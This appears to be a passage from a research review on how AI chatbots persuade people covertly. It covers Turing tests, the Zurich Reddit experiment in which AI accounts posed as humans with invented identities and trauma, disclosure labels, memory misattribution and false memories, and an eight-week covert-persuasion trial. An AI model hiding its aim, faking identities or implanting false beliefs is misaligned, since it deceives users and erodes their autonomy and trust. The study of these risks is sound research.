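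Outside the laboratory, feedback on advice is often slow or ambiguous. If a chatbot tells Ruth to hire a hall before she has enough supporters, she may learn her mistake within a week, when nobody comes. If it recommends the wrong argument for the council meeting, she may never know, because the councillors could have had other reasons for voting against her. But she has friends who can tell her that an idea is bad, whereas the students had to decide alone. The students also risked nothing by changing a quiz answer, so the results don't show that people would keep making sacrifices on bad advice. Trials in which people choose over several weeks whether to follow an AI's advice come closer to testing that.

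### What the actions cost and how long they lasted

Nearly all the actions in these experiments required little of people, whereas Ruth's neighbours gave up their Saturdays. Participants gave a name and an email address, part of a bonus they had just received, or a new answer to a quiz. One task in the 2025 petition experiment took more effort, as participants could click up to 100 times to raise 3p per click for the organisation behind the petition. The persuasive conversations added only 2.3 clicks on average, worth about 7p, and the effect was no longer statistically significant when the petition on child poverty was excluded.

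Nearly all the actions also ended with the session. Signing a petition could lead to further action, because signers agreed to receive emails from an organisation that might later ask for money or time. Hackenburg and colleagues did not keep the signers' names and addresses, so they could not track what signers did afterwards.

The charity experiment is the exception. About four and a half months after the conversations, Hackenburg and colleagues gave returning participants another £1 and asked again how much they wanted to donate. By then, neither the AI nor the canvassers had a detectable effect on donations.

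## Experiments that hide the AI or its purpose

The models in the petition experiments hid their aim from everyone they tried to persuade, so the results can't show how much the hiding helped. To measure that, researchers have to hide the speaker's identity or aim from some participants and reveal it to others.

### Telling an AI from a person

An AI can hide what it is only if people mistake it for a human. The usual check is the Turing test, which Alan Turing proposed in 1950. Jones and Bergen (2026), in *Large language models pass a standard three-party Turing test*, ran what most scholars regard as its original form. An interrogator exchanges text messages with a person and a program at the same time. Both try to seem human, and the interrogator decides which one they think is the person. If interrogators couldn't tell the difference, they would pick the program half the time.

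Students and online workers played 1,023 games of up to five minutes. Interrogators picked GPT-4.5 as the human, over the real one, 73% of the time when it was instructed to play an introverted young person who uses slang and knows internet culture. With the same instructions, LLaMa-3.1-405B was picked 56% of the time. With only a brief instruction to seem human, the rates were 36% for GPT-4.5 and 38% for LLaMa. Interrogators picked ELIZA, a simple rule-based chatbot from the 1960s, 23% of the time, so most of them were paying enough attention to spot a weak imitation.

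A program can seem more human than a real person because interrogators compare each witness with their own idea of how people and machines write, and a model can fit their idea of a person better. Some of those who picked ELIZA as the human did so because it seemed sarcastic or rude, which they didn't expect from an AI.

Jones and Bergen repeated the test with 15-minute games. GPT-5 won 59% of them and LLaMa 56%, although GPT-5's lead over real people was only just statistically significant. Frequent chatbot users were no better than others at finding the human. In the shorter games, interrogators most often made small talk, but those who typed something bizarre or told the witness to ignore its previous instructions were the most accurate. Few people selling a bicycle would try either tactic on a buyer, and they have less reason for suspicion than the interrogators, who knew that one of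 their two witnesses was a machine.

People are better at detecting AI in some other settings. In *Book your room in the Turing Hotel!* (2026), participants joined live group chats with several humans and AI agents and identified the agents with relatively high accuracy, though some agents passed as human. At least until recently, voice was harder to fake than text. None of the speech systems in *Human or Machine?* (2026) passed, while listeners recognised human conversations as human up to 87% of the time in English.

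In *Beyond pass or fail*, Zhao, Pansardi and colleagues (2026) showed people pairs of short written answers, one by a human and one by a GPT model. On a scale where 0 means guessing, people's ability to pick out the human answer fell from 1.10 against GPT-4 to 0.27 against GPT-5. A simple statistical model using features such as punctuation and typing errors could still tell GPT-5's answers from human ones about 92% of the time. A website might be able to detect a hidden AI that its users can't.

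To carry out a long plan, an AI would have to stay disguised for much longer than 15 minutes. Suppose someone talks to a disguised AI once a week and has a 5% chance of realising what it is in each conversation. After 26 weeks, the chance that they still don't know is 0.95²⁶, or about 26%. The 5% is an invented figure, and the chance might fall as the person gets used to the AI. Jones and Bergen found no sign that interrogators did better in 15-minute games with more messages, but they suggest that tests lasting an hour or more would better show how well a model could sustain a deception.

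### The Reddit experiment

The best-known attempt outside the laboratory to persuade people without revealing that an AI was writing took place on r/ChangeMyView, a Reddit forum where people post an opinion and invite others to argue against it. They can award a "delta" to anyone whose reply changes their view.

Between November 2024 and March 2025, researchers at the University of Zurich ran 34 accounts on the forum without telling anyone that an AI wrote the comments. *How Far Did They Go?* (Jaidka and Ahmed, 2026) describes the method and analyses the comments, which Reddit later allowed the forum's moderators to release. The released archive holds 1,532 comments in 1,515 discussions.

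For each post, the system drafted sixteen replies, a language model chose one through a tournament, and an account posted it after a random delay. Some replies were generic. Others used a profile of the person who had posted, with gender, age, ethnicity, location and politics estimated by a second model from their posting history. A third group came from a version of GPT-4o further trained on comments that had won deltas. At least some of the models had instructions to disregard the ethics of what they were doing.

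The researchers contacted the moderators on 17 March 2025, after the study ended, and the moderators told the forum's users about the experiment on 26 April. Users objected that nobody had asked for their consent, that the accounts had profiled them and that the comments claimed false identities, some involving personal trauma. Reddit's chief legal officer called the experiment "deeply wrong on both a moral and legal level". Reddit banned the accounts, the researchers' draft paper was taken offline, and the leader of the study received a formal warning.

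#### What the comments contained

Jaidka and Ahmed found that in 43% of the comments, the account claimed an identity, such as a profession, an ethnicity or an experience. In 46%, it referred to the identity of the person it was answering or of some other group. In one comment, the account claimed to have "worked in tech" and met construction workers who understood social issues better than most political analysts.

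About 65% of the comments appealed to first-hand experience, which the accounts could not have had. Burtell and Woodside counted this lack of experience among an AI's handicaps as a persuader. An AI can get around it by inventing experiences, but people are unlikely to believe them if they know they are talking to an AI.

Three-quarters of the comments cited outside sources such as laws or research, and 93% contained open disagreement, often alongside some concession. According to Jaidka and Ahmed, earlier studies of the same forum found that most human counterarguments contain no claim to authority. Jaidka and Ahmed did not compare the AI comments with human replies in the same discussions, so some of the difference may come from the topics. They used a language model to label the comments. They reviewed a sample of 100 identity labels and found no systematic errors, but with a sample of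 that size, the percentages could still be somewhat inaccurate.

#### Why the deltas are weak evidence

Public reports credited accounts with 6 to 12 deltas each. These show little more than that some people said a comment had changed their view. The posters had volunteered to hear the other side, so they were probably easier to persuade than most people. People also award deltas publicly and soon after reading, perhaps partly from politeness, and nobody asked the posters a month later what they believed. Posters usually read several replies, so others may have contributed to the change of view credited to one.

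The accounts' deltas are hard to compare with those of ordinary users, who choose which posts to answer and rarely write sixteen drafts of a reply. Some forum members also wondered how the researchers knew that the posters were human.

Nobody read the same comments with a label showing that an AI wrote them, which is the largest gap for the question of hidden influence. If a comment by an AI posing as a veteran wins a delta, the cause may be the argument, the claimed military service or both. Researchers can't settle this from the archive, because it doesn't record which model or method produced each comment.

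The experiment shows that hidden AI accounts can operate in public for months, since the moderators learned about them from the researchers. But the accounts left barely more than one comment per discussion, and posting once to each of 1,500 strangers is much easier than deceiving the same person repeatedly.

### Whether it helps to know that it is an AI

*Labeling messages as AI-generated does not reduce their persuasive effects* (Gallegos, Shani and colleagues, 2026) reports the comparison that the Reddit experiment lacked, though with short policy messages. In 2024, 1,601 Americans read an AI-written message about one of four policies, such as paying college athletes. The researchers told some of them that an expert AI model had written it, told others that a human policy expert had, and told the rest nothing about the author. The text was the same for all three groups.

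The messages moved support by an average of 9.7 points on a 0 to 100 scale. The AI label made no measurable difference compared with no label, with an estimated effect of 0.1 points, give or take about two points. People who saw the AI label moved 1.0 point less than those who saw the human label, a difference that could be due to chance.

Many participants in this experiment did not know who had written the message. Among those who saw no label, 39% thought a human had written it, 31% thought an AI had, and the rest weren't sure. When the researchers named an author, 92% of participants believed them. So the result can't be explained by everyone guessing the truth or ignoring the label.

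Some caution is still warranted because the researchers chose policies that people don't feel strongly about and corrected the messages' factual errors by hand. They also called the AI an "expert", which may have made the label more flattering than a real one would be. Older participants did respond about 3 points worse to the AI label than to the human one.

Results from conversations are similar but less consistent. Boissin, Costello and colleagues (2025), in *Dialogues with large language models reduce conspiracy beliefs*, found that talking to a model reduced such beliefs even when people thought it was human. According to Gallegos and colleagues, the effect did not differ significantly between the AI and human labels. But *Chatbots reduce health-related conspiracy beliefs* concludes that its chatbot succeeded despite people's awareness that it was an AI. The review *Generative AI, Health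 Misinformation, and Medical Deepfakes* describes a similar result, possibly from the same experiment. Among 554 people who discussed COVID-19 conspiracy theories with a model, belief fell further if they thought they were talking to a human. So hiding the AI may make it somewhat more persuasive on certain subjects.

Earlier studies often reported a larger penalty for AI authorship. The survey *Persuasion with Large Language Models* (2024) describes one in which people judged arguments less persuasive if they carried an AI label. But people may rate a message as less persuasive because an AI wrote it and still change their opinion after reading it, so such ratings don't measure whether the arguments persuaded them.

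Labels on pictures have a clearer effect. In two experiments, *Labeling AI-generated media online* found that warning labels on AI-generated images reduced belief in the images' implied claims by 0.21 and 0.25 standard deviations. This makes sense because a picture of a flooded street is evidence of a flood only if it is a real photograph, while an argument about flood insurance can be just as good if an AI wrote it.

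Personal testimony, like a photograph, depends on its source more than an argument does. If a comment is convincing because its writer claims to have been a trauma counsellor, readers who learn that an AI wrote it lose their reason to believe it. The messages in Gallegos and colleagues' experiment contained facts and arguments, so the result may not apply to comments like those on Reddit. An AI that spends months posing as a friend would depend even more on a false identity, because its influence would come from the friendship.

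For factual persuasion, though, hiding that the speaker is an AI seems to help little. Consistent with this, Hackenburg and colleagues' slowed-down AI seemed more human but persuaded people less.

### Whether it helps to know what the AI wants

Rauchfleisch and Jungherr (2026), in *Toward Meaningful Transparency for AI Chatbots*, tested the effect of revealing an AI's aim. In late July 2026, 1,500 UK adults each discussed one of 60 policies with a chatbot. The chatbot ran on GPT-5.6 Terra and used the most effective instructions from Hackenburg and colleagues' 2025 trial, which told it to persuade people with facts and not to reveal that it was doing so. Participants wrote between two and six messages and rated their support for the policy before and after the conversation.

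The chatbot was the same for everyone, and its server had no information about who had seen which notice. The researchers randomly assigned people to one of three versions:

- *No notice*: an ordinary chat window.
- *AI label*: a card before the chat stating that the partner was an AI chatbot and not a person, and a banner that stayed on the screen.
- *AI label and purpose*: the same card with the added information that the chatbot had instructions to change the person's opinion, the position it would argue for, its method, the main text of its instructions, and the fact that it had been told to hide its goal.

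| Notice | Average change in support (points) | Took the chatbot for an AI |
|---|---|---|
| None | 12.6 | 98% |
| AI label | 13.1 | 99% |
| AI label and purpose | 6.3 | 99% |

After the researchers adjusted for people's starting views, the difference between the label and no notice was 0.06 points. They had decided in advance to treat any difference under 3.7 points as practically no effect, and the uncertainty range fell well within that limit. Revealing the purpose reduced the change by 6.8 points compared with the label alone, with a range of 4.4 to 9.3. Someone who began at 50 would end at about 63 with only the label and about 56 with the full notice.

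The last column shows why the label had no effect. Nearly all participants already knew they were talking to an AI, and almost 30% of those who saw no label later remembered seeing one. The experiment therefore tests the effect of hiding the AI's aim, but provides very little evidence about the effect of hiding that the speaker is an AI. Gallegos and colleagues' trial is more informative about the latter because readers who saw no label were unsure who had written the message.

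#### How the notice worked

People who knew the purpose argued back more. Of those who saw the full notice, 15.5% used a phrase such as "I disagree" or "not convinced" in the chat, compared with about 7% of the others. They also reported more silent objections, found the chatbot colder and more manipulative, and supported stronger penalties for the campaign behind it. They weren't noticeably angrier and didn't leave sooner, and they wrote slightly more messages than people who saw no notice. Outside a paid study, many might have closed the window as soon as they saw the notice.

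In the prosecutor-judge model, a judge who knows the prosecutor's aim but can't see how the prosecutor chose his tests ignores his reports. The participants didn't go that far, and they had some reason not to. A chatbot's facts can be true and useful even if it picked them to support one side, and people could check some of the facts.

The halving may understate how much an assistant that people believe to be neutral would gain from hiding its aim. Every participant in this trial learned that a campaign promoting the policy was behind the conversation, so even those who saw no notice had a clue about its purpose. On average, they already agreed slightly that the chatbot was trying to influence them.

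Rauchfleisch and Jungherr's experiment may overstate how much influence a campaign would lose by openly announcing its aim. The full notice revealed both that the chatbot was meant to persuade and that it had been instructed to hide this, so some of the lost influence may be a reaction to the attempted secrecy. The experiment can't separate the effects of the different parts of the notice. In Lin and colleagues' study, an openly persuasive AI still changed voters' views.

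Finally, the researchers chose policies on which chatbots had been especially persuasive before, and every group had a persuasive conversation. The table shows changes from before the conversation to after it, and a small part of each change might have occurred anyway. This doesn't undermine the difference between the randomly assigned groups. The estimated effect of the notice also went in the same direction on all 60 policies.

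*Perceived political bias in large language models reduces persuasive abilities* supports the general idea that people resist a source if they suspect its motives. Participants talked with ChatGPT about common misconceptions in economics, and the model persuaded them less if they had reason to think it was politically biased.

All of this evidence concerns opinions measured right after one conversation. Rauchfleisch and Jungherr didn't offer anyone a petition to sign, and in the petition experiments, changes in attitude were poor predictors of changes in action. Someone like Ruth, who already opposes closing the pool, might sign just as readily after learning that the chatbot wanted her to. One conversation also can't show whether people would remember a notice after months of use or stop reading it. Testing that would take a longer trial, such as the eight-week covert one discussed later.

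### What EU law requires

Article 50 of the EU's AI Act began to apply on 2 August 2026, two days after Rauchfleisch and Jungherr finished collecting their data. Its first paragraph requires companies that provide chatbots and similar systems to make sure users know they are dealing with an AI. The law doesn't prescribe how the notice should look. It also doesn't require the company to reveal what the system has been instructed to achieve or who benefits.

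Article 5 deals with purpose and effect, but it bans harmful manipulation and imposes no general duty to disclose. Hiding a system's aim doesn't breach it if the system uses no manipulative techniques or is unlikely to cause significant harm.

The furniture shop whose assistant secretly favours one brand of mattress can satisfy Article 50 by labelling the assistant as an AI. If the assistant's statements are accurate and the worst result is that a customer pays slightly too much for a mattress, Article 5 probably doesn't apply, though consumer law might. The same holds for a chatbot that uses facts to win support for a housing policy without disclosing the campaign behind it.

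The label therefore reveals that people are talking to an AI, which made little difference to persuasion in these experiments. It leaves out the AI's purpose, which cut persuasion in half when people knew it. The label can still be useful, because people may want to know that they are talking to a machine for reasons unrelated to persuasion. It would also prevent an AI from using false life stories, as the Reddit accounts did.

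Rauchfleisch and Jungherr suggest borrowing from the EU's separate rules on political advertising, which require advertisers to label political ads, name the sponsor and explain how they used personal data to target them. Those rules don't cover chatbots. A similar rule for chatbots would depend on operators describing their instructions honestly, so Rauchfleisch and Jungherr argue that these disclosures should be binding and open to audit. But an operator can't disclose an aim it doesn't know about, such as one a model has learned from users' ratings.

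Any notice in a chat window also reaches only the person chatting, so Ruth would see it but the eleven neighbours she told about the campaign would not.

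## Experiments on forgetting where an idea came from

Ruth can see from a label in the chat window in March that she is talking to an AI and still forget by June that the AI suggested the campaign. Psychologists have studied this kind of forgetting for decades.

### How people work out where a thought came from

Marcia Johnson, Shahin Hashtroudi and Stephen Lindsay set out the main theory, the source monitoring framework, in 1993. They proposed that people infer where a memory came from by examining its features, such as sights and sounds, the time and place, feelings, and traces of the mental effort that produced it. Ruth will conclude that the idea came from the chatbot if she remembers the chat window and the line about a campaign, but she may conclude that it was hers if she mostly remembers lying awake planning her first leaflet. When these features don't make the source clear, people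 rely on cruder cues, such as how familiar the idea feels.

The inference can fail, and one result is unintended plagiarism, in which someone mistakes another person's idea for their own. *The AI Memory Gap* (Zindulka, Goller and colleagues, 2025) reviews this research. In an experiment by Landau and Marsh, participants alternated between solving word puzzles and copying sentences from the experimenter, and later got the source of much of the material wrong. Other researchers have found similar errors in brainstorming and group recall.

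Effort doesn't reliably prevent the error. People usually recognise material they produced better than material they only read. But when their own material closely resembles someone else's, having produced it can make the two harder to tell apart.

### Defending choices and claiming actions

Petter Johansson and Lars Hall study choice blindness, people's failure to notice when someone swaps what they chose for something else. In a typical experiment, a participant picks the more attractive of two faces, the researcher secretly switches the faces, and the participant explains why they chose the one they had in fact rejected.

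In *How the Polls Can Be Both Spot On and Dead Wrong*, Hall, Strandberg and colleagues (2013) tried this with political views during a Swedish general election. Participants answered a survey on issues that divided the left and right coalitions. The researchers used sleight of hand to alter the answers to fit the opposing coalition, then asked participants to explain them. Participants detected no more than 22% of the altered answers.

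Other teams have reproduced the basic effect but not all of its consequences. In *A massive experiment on choice blindness in political decisions*, Rieznik, Moscovich and colleagues (2017) found no change in voting intentions in Argentina, although there had been one in Sweden. Their participants were also less confident in altered answers than in genuine ones, even when they hadn't noticed the alteration. In the United States, *Depolarizing American voters* found that false feedback made people see themselves as more open to competing candidates, "at least momentarily".

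It isn't clear how long such shifts last. *Manipulation Detection and Preference Alterations in a Choice Blindness Paradigm* replicated choice blindness for faces in Singapore, but two weeks later the swaps had no detectable effect on how attractive participants found the faces. The paper contrasts this result with a study by Sharot and colleagues, in which preference changes after a choice seemed to last more than two years.

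Choice blindness is better evidence about how people explain their choices than about lasting influence. People can fluently explain a choice they never made, so even a sincere and convincing explanation from Ruth wouldn't show that the campaign was her idea.

People can also be wrong about whether they caused an action. Wegner and Wheatley's *Apparent Mental Causation* (1999) argues that we feel we willed an act when we thought of it beforehand, the thought matched the act, and nothing else seems to have caused it. In their "I Spy" experiment, a participant and an accomplice of the researchers rested their hands on a board attached to a computer mouse. They moved a cursor around a screen full of objects for about 30 seconds, then stopped. Meanwhile, the participant heard words, including some that named objects on the screen, through headphones.

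In some rounds the accomplice secretly forced the cursor to stop on a particular object. When participants had heard the object's name just beforehand, they tended to say they had intended the stop. They answered on a scale from 0 ("I allowed the stop to happen") to 100 ("I intended to make the stop").

According to *Scientific Challenges to Free Will and Moral Responsibility*, participants gave an average rating of only 56 when the accomplice let them stop the cursor freely, so they were unsure even about their own stops. Their hands were also on the board in the forced rounds, so they may have been reporting a share in a joint movement. *The Senses of Agency and Ownership*, a review, says that a few studies, including this one, give the theory "some support". The theory therefore rests on less evidence than choice blindness does.

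If the theory is right, Ruth would easily feel that the campaign was hers, because she thought about a campaign before she began one and what she did matched the thought. The chatbot is another cause, but by June she may hardly think of it.

### Writing assistants that take a side

Programs that finish people's sentences can give writers an idea just before they act on it. In *Co-Writing with Opinionated Language Models Affects Users' Views*, Jakesch and colleagues (2023) asked 1,506 Americans to write a short post about whether social media is good for society. A control group wrote alone, while the others received suggestions from a language model that the researchers had set up to favour one side.

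People with a supportive assistant were about twice as likely as the control group to argue that social media is good, and a critical assistant doubled arguments that it is bad. The convenience of accepting suggestions explains only part of this, since participants wrote 63% of their sentences without accepting any. In a survey afterwards, 45% of those with the supportive assistant said that social media is good for society, compared with 35% of the control group. The supportive assistant shifted attitudes by 0.22 standard deviations and the critical one by 0.19.

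Few participants noticed the bias. Only 10% of those whose view the assistant supported and 30% of those whose view it opposed found its suggestions unbalanced. Only about a third of the first group and a fifth of the second thought it had inspired or changed their argument. They answered minutes after writing, so most of them must never have recognised the influence, rather than forgotten it.

*AI autocomplete suggestions covertly change how users think about important topics* (Dolan, 2026) describes two follow-up experiments that Sterling Williams-Ceci, Jakesch and colleagues published in *Science Advances*. In the first, 1,485 people wrote about standardised testing in education. Suggestions in favour of testing moved opinion by nearly half a point on a five-point scale compared with writing without suggestions. Opinion shifted even among the roughly 30% who accepted none of the suggested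 words. People who read the same arguments as a list before writing shifted less, so the arguments alone don't explain the effect.

The second experiment, with 1,097 people, covered the death penalty, voting rights for felons, genetically modified organisms and fracking. Unlike Jakesch and colleagues, the researchers had measured participants' opinions weeks earlier, so they could see how far each person moved. The opinions of people who saw the biased suggestions again shifted towards the assistant's side, while the control group's didn't. Most of those who saw the suggestions called the assistant reasonable and balanced, and most denied that it had influenced them.

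The researchers can't say which process caused the shift. People may have adjusted their stated opinion to match what they had written, or inferred their opinion from it. The suggested arguments may also have come to mind more easily.

Some participants received a warning about the bias before writing and others straight afterwards, but neither group shifted less than people who received none. "Nothing helped," team member Mor Naaman told the press, according to Scientific American's *AI autocomplete doesn’t just change how you write*.

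This differs from Rauchfleisch and Jungherr's trial, in which a notice about a chatbot's purpose halved the chatbot's effect, and from *Warning people about the risk of AI error*, in which warnings made people less likely to adopt an AI's bias when classifying images of fictitious tissue samples. The tasks may explain the difference. People can argue with a chatbot or look at a tissue sample again, but when they are shown a suggested ending to a half-finished sentence, they are prompted only to accept it or keep typing. The warnings also differed in content.

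#### How a suggestion becomes the writer's own

Bhat, Aubin Le Quéré and colleagues (2026), in *Reactive Writers*, studied how people write with a one-sided assistant. They interviewed 19 people immediately after the task, replaying each session to prompt their memories. Suggestions typically appeared after a two-second pause in typing, often before the writers had worked out what they thought. The writers then judged the suggestion and built on it instead of searching their own memory for ideas.

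The writers still felt fully in control because they could always edit the text. But in records of 1,291 writing sessions, seeing suggestions on a topic strongly predicted that the topic would appear in the finished essay, even after the researchers accounted for text that writers had accepted directly. An assistant can therefore influence what someone writes about even when the person writes most of the words.

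### Default summaries that move opinion

The assistants in these experiments had instructions to take a side, but a chatbot can also shift opinion without such instructions. In the preregistered study *How latent and prompting biases in AI-generated historical narratives influence opinions* (*PNAS Nexus*, 2026), Shu, Karell and colleagues gave 1,912 Americans summaries of two historical events. These were the Seattle General Strike of 1919, when 65,000 workers stopped work, and a series of student protests in 1968 that led universities to set up Ethnic Studies departments.

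One group of participants read Wikipedia's accounts. A second group read accounts by GPT-4o, which the researchers had told to write as a historian and teacher. Two more groups read GPT-4o accounts with a deliberate liberal or conservative slant. All the AI accounts were factually accurate. Participants then gave their opinions on related issues, such as when strikes are appropriate, on a scale from 1 (extremely conservative) to 5 (extremely liberal).

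| Summary | Average opinion (1 to 5) | Difference from Wikipedia (SD) |
|---|---|---|
| Wikipedia | 3.47 | – |
| GPT-4o, default | 3.57 | 0.14 |
| GPT-4o, liberal slant | 3.67 | 0.28 |
| GPT-4o, conservative slant | 3.36 | −0.13 |

The average reader of the default summary was more liberal than about 56% of Wikipedia's readers. This effect was half that of the deliberately liberal version, though nobody had asked for the default summary to lean liberal. The effect was statistically significant only in the full sample, not among liberals, moderates or conservatives separately.

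The comparison can't show which account was more neutral, because Wikipedia's editors also have to choose what to emphasise. Participants gave their opinions right after reading, so the study doesn't show how long the effect lasted. Karell calls the effects "modest" in AlphaGalileo's *AI’s hidden bias*, but adds that they could compound for people who often ask chatbots for facts. The study did not test repeated use, and the effects could instead level off once readers have absorbed the slant.

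A chatbot could therefore have biased Ruth's view of campaigns through its account of how other towns saved their pools, even if nobody wanted her to start a campaign. She could have detected only what the account emphasized.

### Remembering what an AI contributed

People can also forget who contributed an idea, even if they knew at the time. Zindulka and colleagues tested this in a preregistered experiment with 184 people in the UK and the US. Each participant worked on eight problems, such as plastic waste in the ocean. Each problem needed five short ideas and a sentence explaining each one. Participants wrote half of the ideas and half of the sentences, and a chatbot supplied the rest, in all four combinations. Participants did not know that a memory test would follow.

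About a week later, participants saw their 40 sentences mixed with 20 new ones. For each sentence they remembered working on, they said whether they had come up with the idea alone or with AI, and whether they had written the sentence alone or with AI.

| Source of the idea | Source of the sentence | Correct about the idea | Correct about the sentence |
|---|---|---|---|
| Participant | Participant | 92.4% | 91.5% |
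| AI | Participant | 37.7% | 79.0% |
| Participant | AI | 64.0% | 80.0% |
| AI | AI | 79.3% | 89.2% |

When the AI had supplied an idea and participants had put it into words, they correctly identified the idea's source only 37.7% of the time, compared with the 50% expected from guessing. This means they claimed more than 60% of these ideas as their own. Bhat and colleagues observed the same combination, in which the assistant supplies a direction and the writer develops it.

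The source monitoring framework explains how people can do worse than chance. The test showed participants the sentence but not the original idea, and 58% said they had used clues such as writing style. A sentence in their own style suggested that the idea was also theirs. When the AI had phrased their idea, the same clue misled them the other way, and they attributed about 36% of those ideas to the AI.

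Participants rarely knew when they were wrong. When asked about the AI ideas they had written up, they rated their confidence at 80 out of 100 on average, and they were about as confident in wrong answers as in right ones.

People may claim too much out of pride as well as because of faulty memory. *College students' metacognitive awareness of generative-AI reliance* found that students who could use ChatGPT freely were more self-serving in explaining their results, by 0.41 standard deviations, than students who also had to reflect on their decisions. Pride could also partly explain Ruth's answer to the reporter.

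Zindulka and colleagues' task also made it easy for participants to confuse their own ideas with the chatbot's. They worked through 40 ideas in about 75 minutes, switched constantly between working alone and with the chatbot, and had no stake in the results. Ruth, by contrast, has only one campaign to keep track of, and it matters to her.

#### False memories

A chatbot can also add false details to a person's memory. *Conversational AI Powered by Large Language Models Amplifies False Memories* (2024) tested this with misleading questions about a robbery, such as one about a tattoo that none of the robbers had. A chatbot that composed its own replies produced false memories in 36.4% of responses, nearly three times the control group's rate. A chatbot with a fixed script produced them in 26.8%, and a survey with misleading questions in 21.6%. The first chatbot told people that their wrong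 answers were correct, and earlier research had found that such confirmation strengthens false memories.

The rate for that chatbot was 36.8% a week later, so the false memories had not faded. A chatbot that asked Ruth when she first thought of the campaign, and then praised her for the idea, might distort her memory of where the idea came from in the same way. But the experiment tested only memory of the crime, and remembering a stranger's tattoo is different from remembering why you decided to do something.

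### What a study of a months-long project would need to measure

Months of work could make the source of an idea harder to remember. Ruth forms another memory of her own effort with every phone call and hall booking, and each time she tells the story she may rehearse a version without the chatbot. But she may also remember the evening the idea came up, because she reorganised her spring around it. Friends will ask her about it, and she can reread the chat. A one-week test of forty minor ideas doesn't show which tendency is stronger.

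A study that could answer the question would need to:

- record what participants were already planning before the chatbot made its suggestion
- choose at random who receives the suggestion
- track what people do over several months, without relying only on their own accounts
- ask openly where the project came from before mentioning AI
- include suggestions from another source, such as a friend or a leaflet, to see whether people forget an AI's suggestions more often.

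Asking people in the first month where an idea came from may make them more likely to remember the source later, so the researchers would also have to question different participants at different times. Researchers can check who mentioned an idea first in the chat logs of users who treat a chatbot's project as their own, but these logs lack a control group.

The study would also have to be large, because few people start a long project after one suggestion. Suppose 2% of people would start one without the suggestion and 5% would with it. With 1,000 people in each group, 20 would start a project without the suggestion and 50 would with it, so the suggestion would account for about 30 projects. If 30 of those 50 people said the project was their own idea, that would be 60%, with a margin of error of about 14 percentage points.

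Even that figure would be hard to interpret because, as in the petition example, nobody could tell which 30 projects the suggestion caused. Some of the other 20 people may be right to call the idea their own, even if the chatbot mentioned it too.

It would also help to tell a random half of the participants where the idea came from and see whether they carry on. Telling readers that an AI wrote a policy message didn't make it less persuasive, and Ruth might keep campaigning after looking back at her old chats. If most participants carried on after being told, forgetting the source would matter less for whether people continue than for whether they can ask who wanted the project in the first place.

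Zindulka and colleagues wrote in 2025 that no systematic study had examined how writers remember the sources of ideas and texts after working with AI, so it is unlikely that anyone had tested this for months-long projects by then. *The AI Memory Gap* comes closest, but it tested participants' memory after only a week and did not require them to act on their ideas.

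## Trials that last days, weeks or months

Most experiments so far ended within about an hour, so they don't show whether an AI gains influence as people get used to it. The closest test of the whole question is an eight-week field experiment with 3,160 participants, which Kalla and colleagues released on 26 November 2026. Whenever a particular economic policy came up, the chatbot argued against the participant's view without revealing that it was trying to change that view.

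The covert chatbot moved opinion by 0.034 standard deviations. One open persuasive conversation moved it by 0.36, more than ten times as far. If answers follow a bell curve, the covert chatbot moved the average person past about 1% of everyone else, and the open conversation moved them past about 14%. On a question with only two possible answers, the covert chatbot shifted opinion by 1 percentage point and the open conversation by 21.

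The covert effect is so small that it might be zero. If half the participants had the persuasive version, a simple comparison between the halves would have a margin of error of about 0.07 standard deviations. Adjusting for participants' earlier answers can narrow that margin. Even without that adjustment, a trial of this size makes an effect near 0.36 unlikely.

A shift of one percentage point could still interest a campaign, since it amounts to 10,000 people among a million users, but it is of little use to a planner who needs one particular person to do something. The result also counts against Barnes's scenario, in which an assistant earns its user's trust through everyday reliability. Eight weeks were apparently not enough to earn that trust, at least on this policy.

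### Why the covert effect was so small

The chatbot could argue for its side only when the policy came up, so the average effect of 0.034 could have come about in different ways. At one extreme, the chatbot was as persuasive as the open conversation whenever the policy came up, and had no effect on people who never mentioned it. The policy would then have come up with about 9% of participants (0.034 ÷ 0.36 ≈ 0.09), and a covert chatbot would be dangerous to the few people who raise its subject. At the other extreme, everyone discussed the policy and the covert arguments hardly worked, which would mean that a covert chatbot is weak with everybody.

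Politics is a minor use of chatbots for many people. *What does ChatGPT say about the election?* (CITP Blog, 2026), from a Princeton research centre, cites surveys in which 8% to 40% of US adults had used AI for election information, depending on how the question was asked. Presumably fewer would bring up a particular economic policy with a chatbot in any given eight weeks.

A covert chatbot could raise the subject itself, but if it moves from a soup recipe to taxation, its user has reason to wonder why. To stay covert, it therefore has to pass up some chances to raise the subject. Ruth's chatbot wouldn't have faced this problem, because she brought up the swimming pool herself.

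The effect may also have faded, since some participants may have discussed the policy weeks before the researchers asked about it. Fading probably isn't the whole explanation, because if about a third of the effect lasted a month, as in Lin and colleagues' voter experiments, 0.12 of the 0.36 would remain.

Secrecy is unlikely to have weakened the arguments. In Rauchfleisch and Jungherr's trial, people who knew a chatbot's purpose resisted it more, so a covert chatbot should have had an advantage in each conversation. *Just the Facts* (2026) casts some doubt on how general that advantage is. When the researchers told participants that an AI would try to talk them out of a conspiracy theory, belief still fell by 9.1 points. The warning reduced the effect by an estimated 1.8 points, though the true reduction could be anywhere from zero to 6 points. Belief fell by about 11 points without the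 warning, so a 6-point reduction would roughly halve the effect, as the notice did in Rauchfleisch and Jungherr's trial. That notice was also much more detailed.

*Just the Facts* also tested what makes a conversation with an AI persuasive. The AI did clearly worse only when it could not use evidence or reasoned counterarguments. It did about as well when it kept its replies short, using about half as many words per conversation (588 instead of 1,226). A covert chatbot may therefore not need to write at length, although a remark slipped into an answer about something else is much shorter than 588 words.

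Kalla and colleagues' trial concerned only opinion, on one policy and with one tactic, and the chatbot had to argue against people's existing views, which is harder than reinforcing them. In the petition experiments, the extra signatures came mainly from people who already supported the cause. A chatbot that reinforced its users' existing views for eight weeks might lead them to act more, without any change in opinion that a survey could detect.

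Ordinary chatbots already slant their answers slightly towards the user's politics. In a study described on the CITP Blog, 160 ChatGPT users asked the same election questions in their own accounts just before the 2026 US midterm elections, with the chatbot's memory of earlier conversations on and then off. With memory on, the answers moved 0.10 standard deviations towards the user's own party. The slant seemed to come from what the answers emphasised. Only 2 of 576 answers to requests for voting advice explicitly recommended how to vote. The results are preliminary and the shift is small, but users normally see only one version of an answer, so they can't notice a difference in emphasis.

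### A week of friendship, then a request

Gressel, Pankajakshan and colleagues (2025), in *Love, Lies, and Language Models*, tested a different tactic, in which an AI poses as a person, builds trust and then asks for something. They modelled it on romance scams but kept the conversations platonic and the request harmless.

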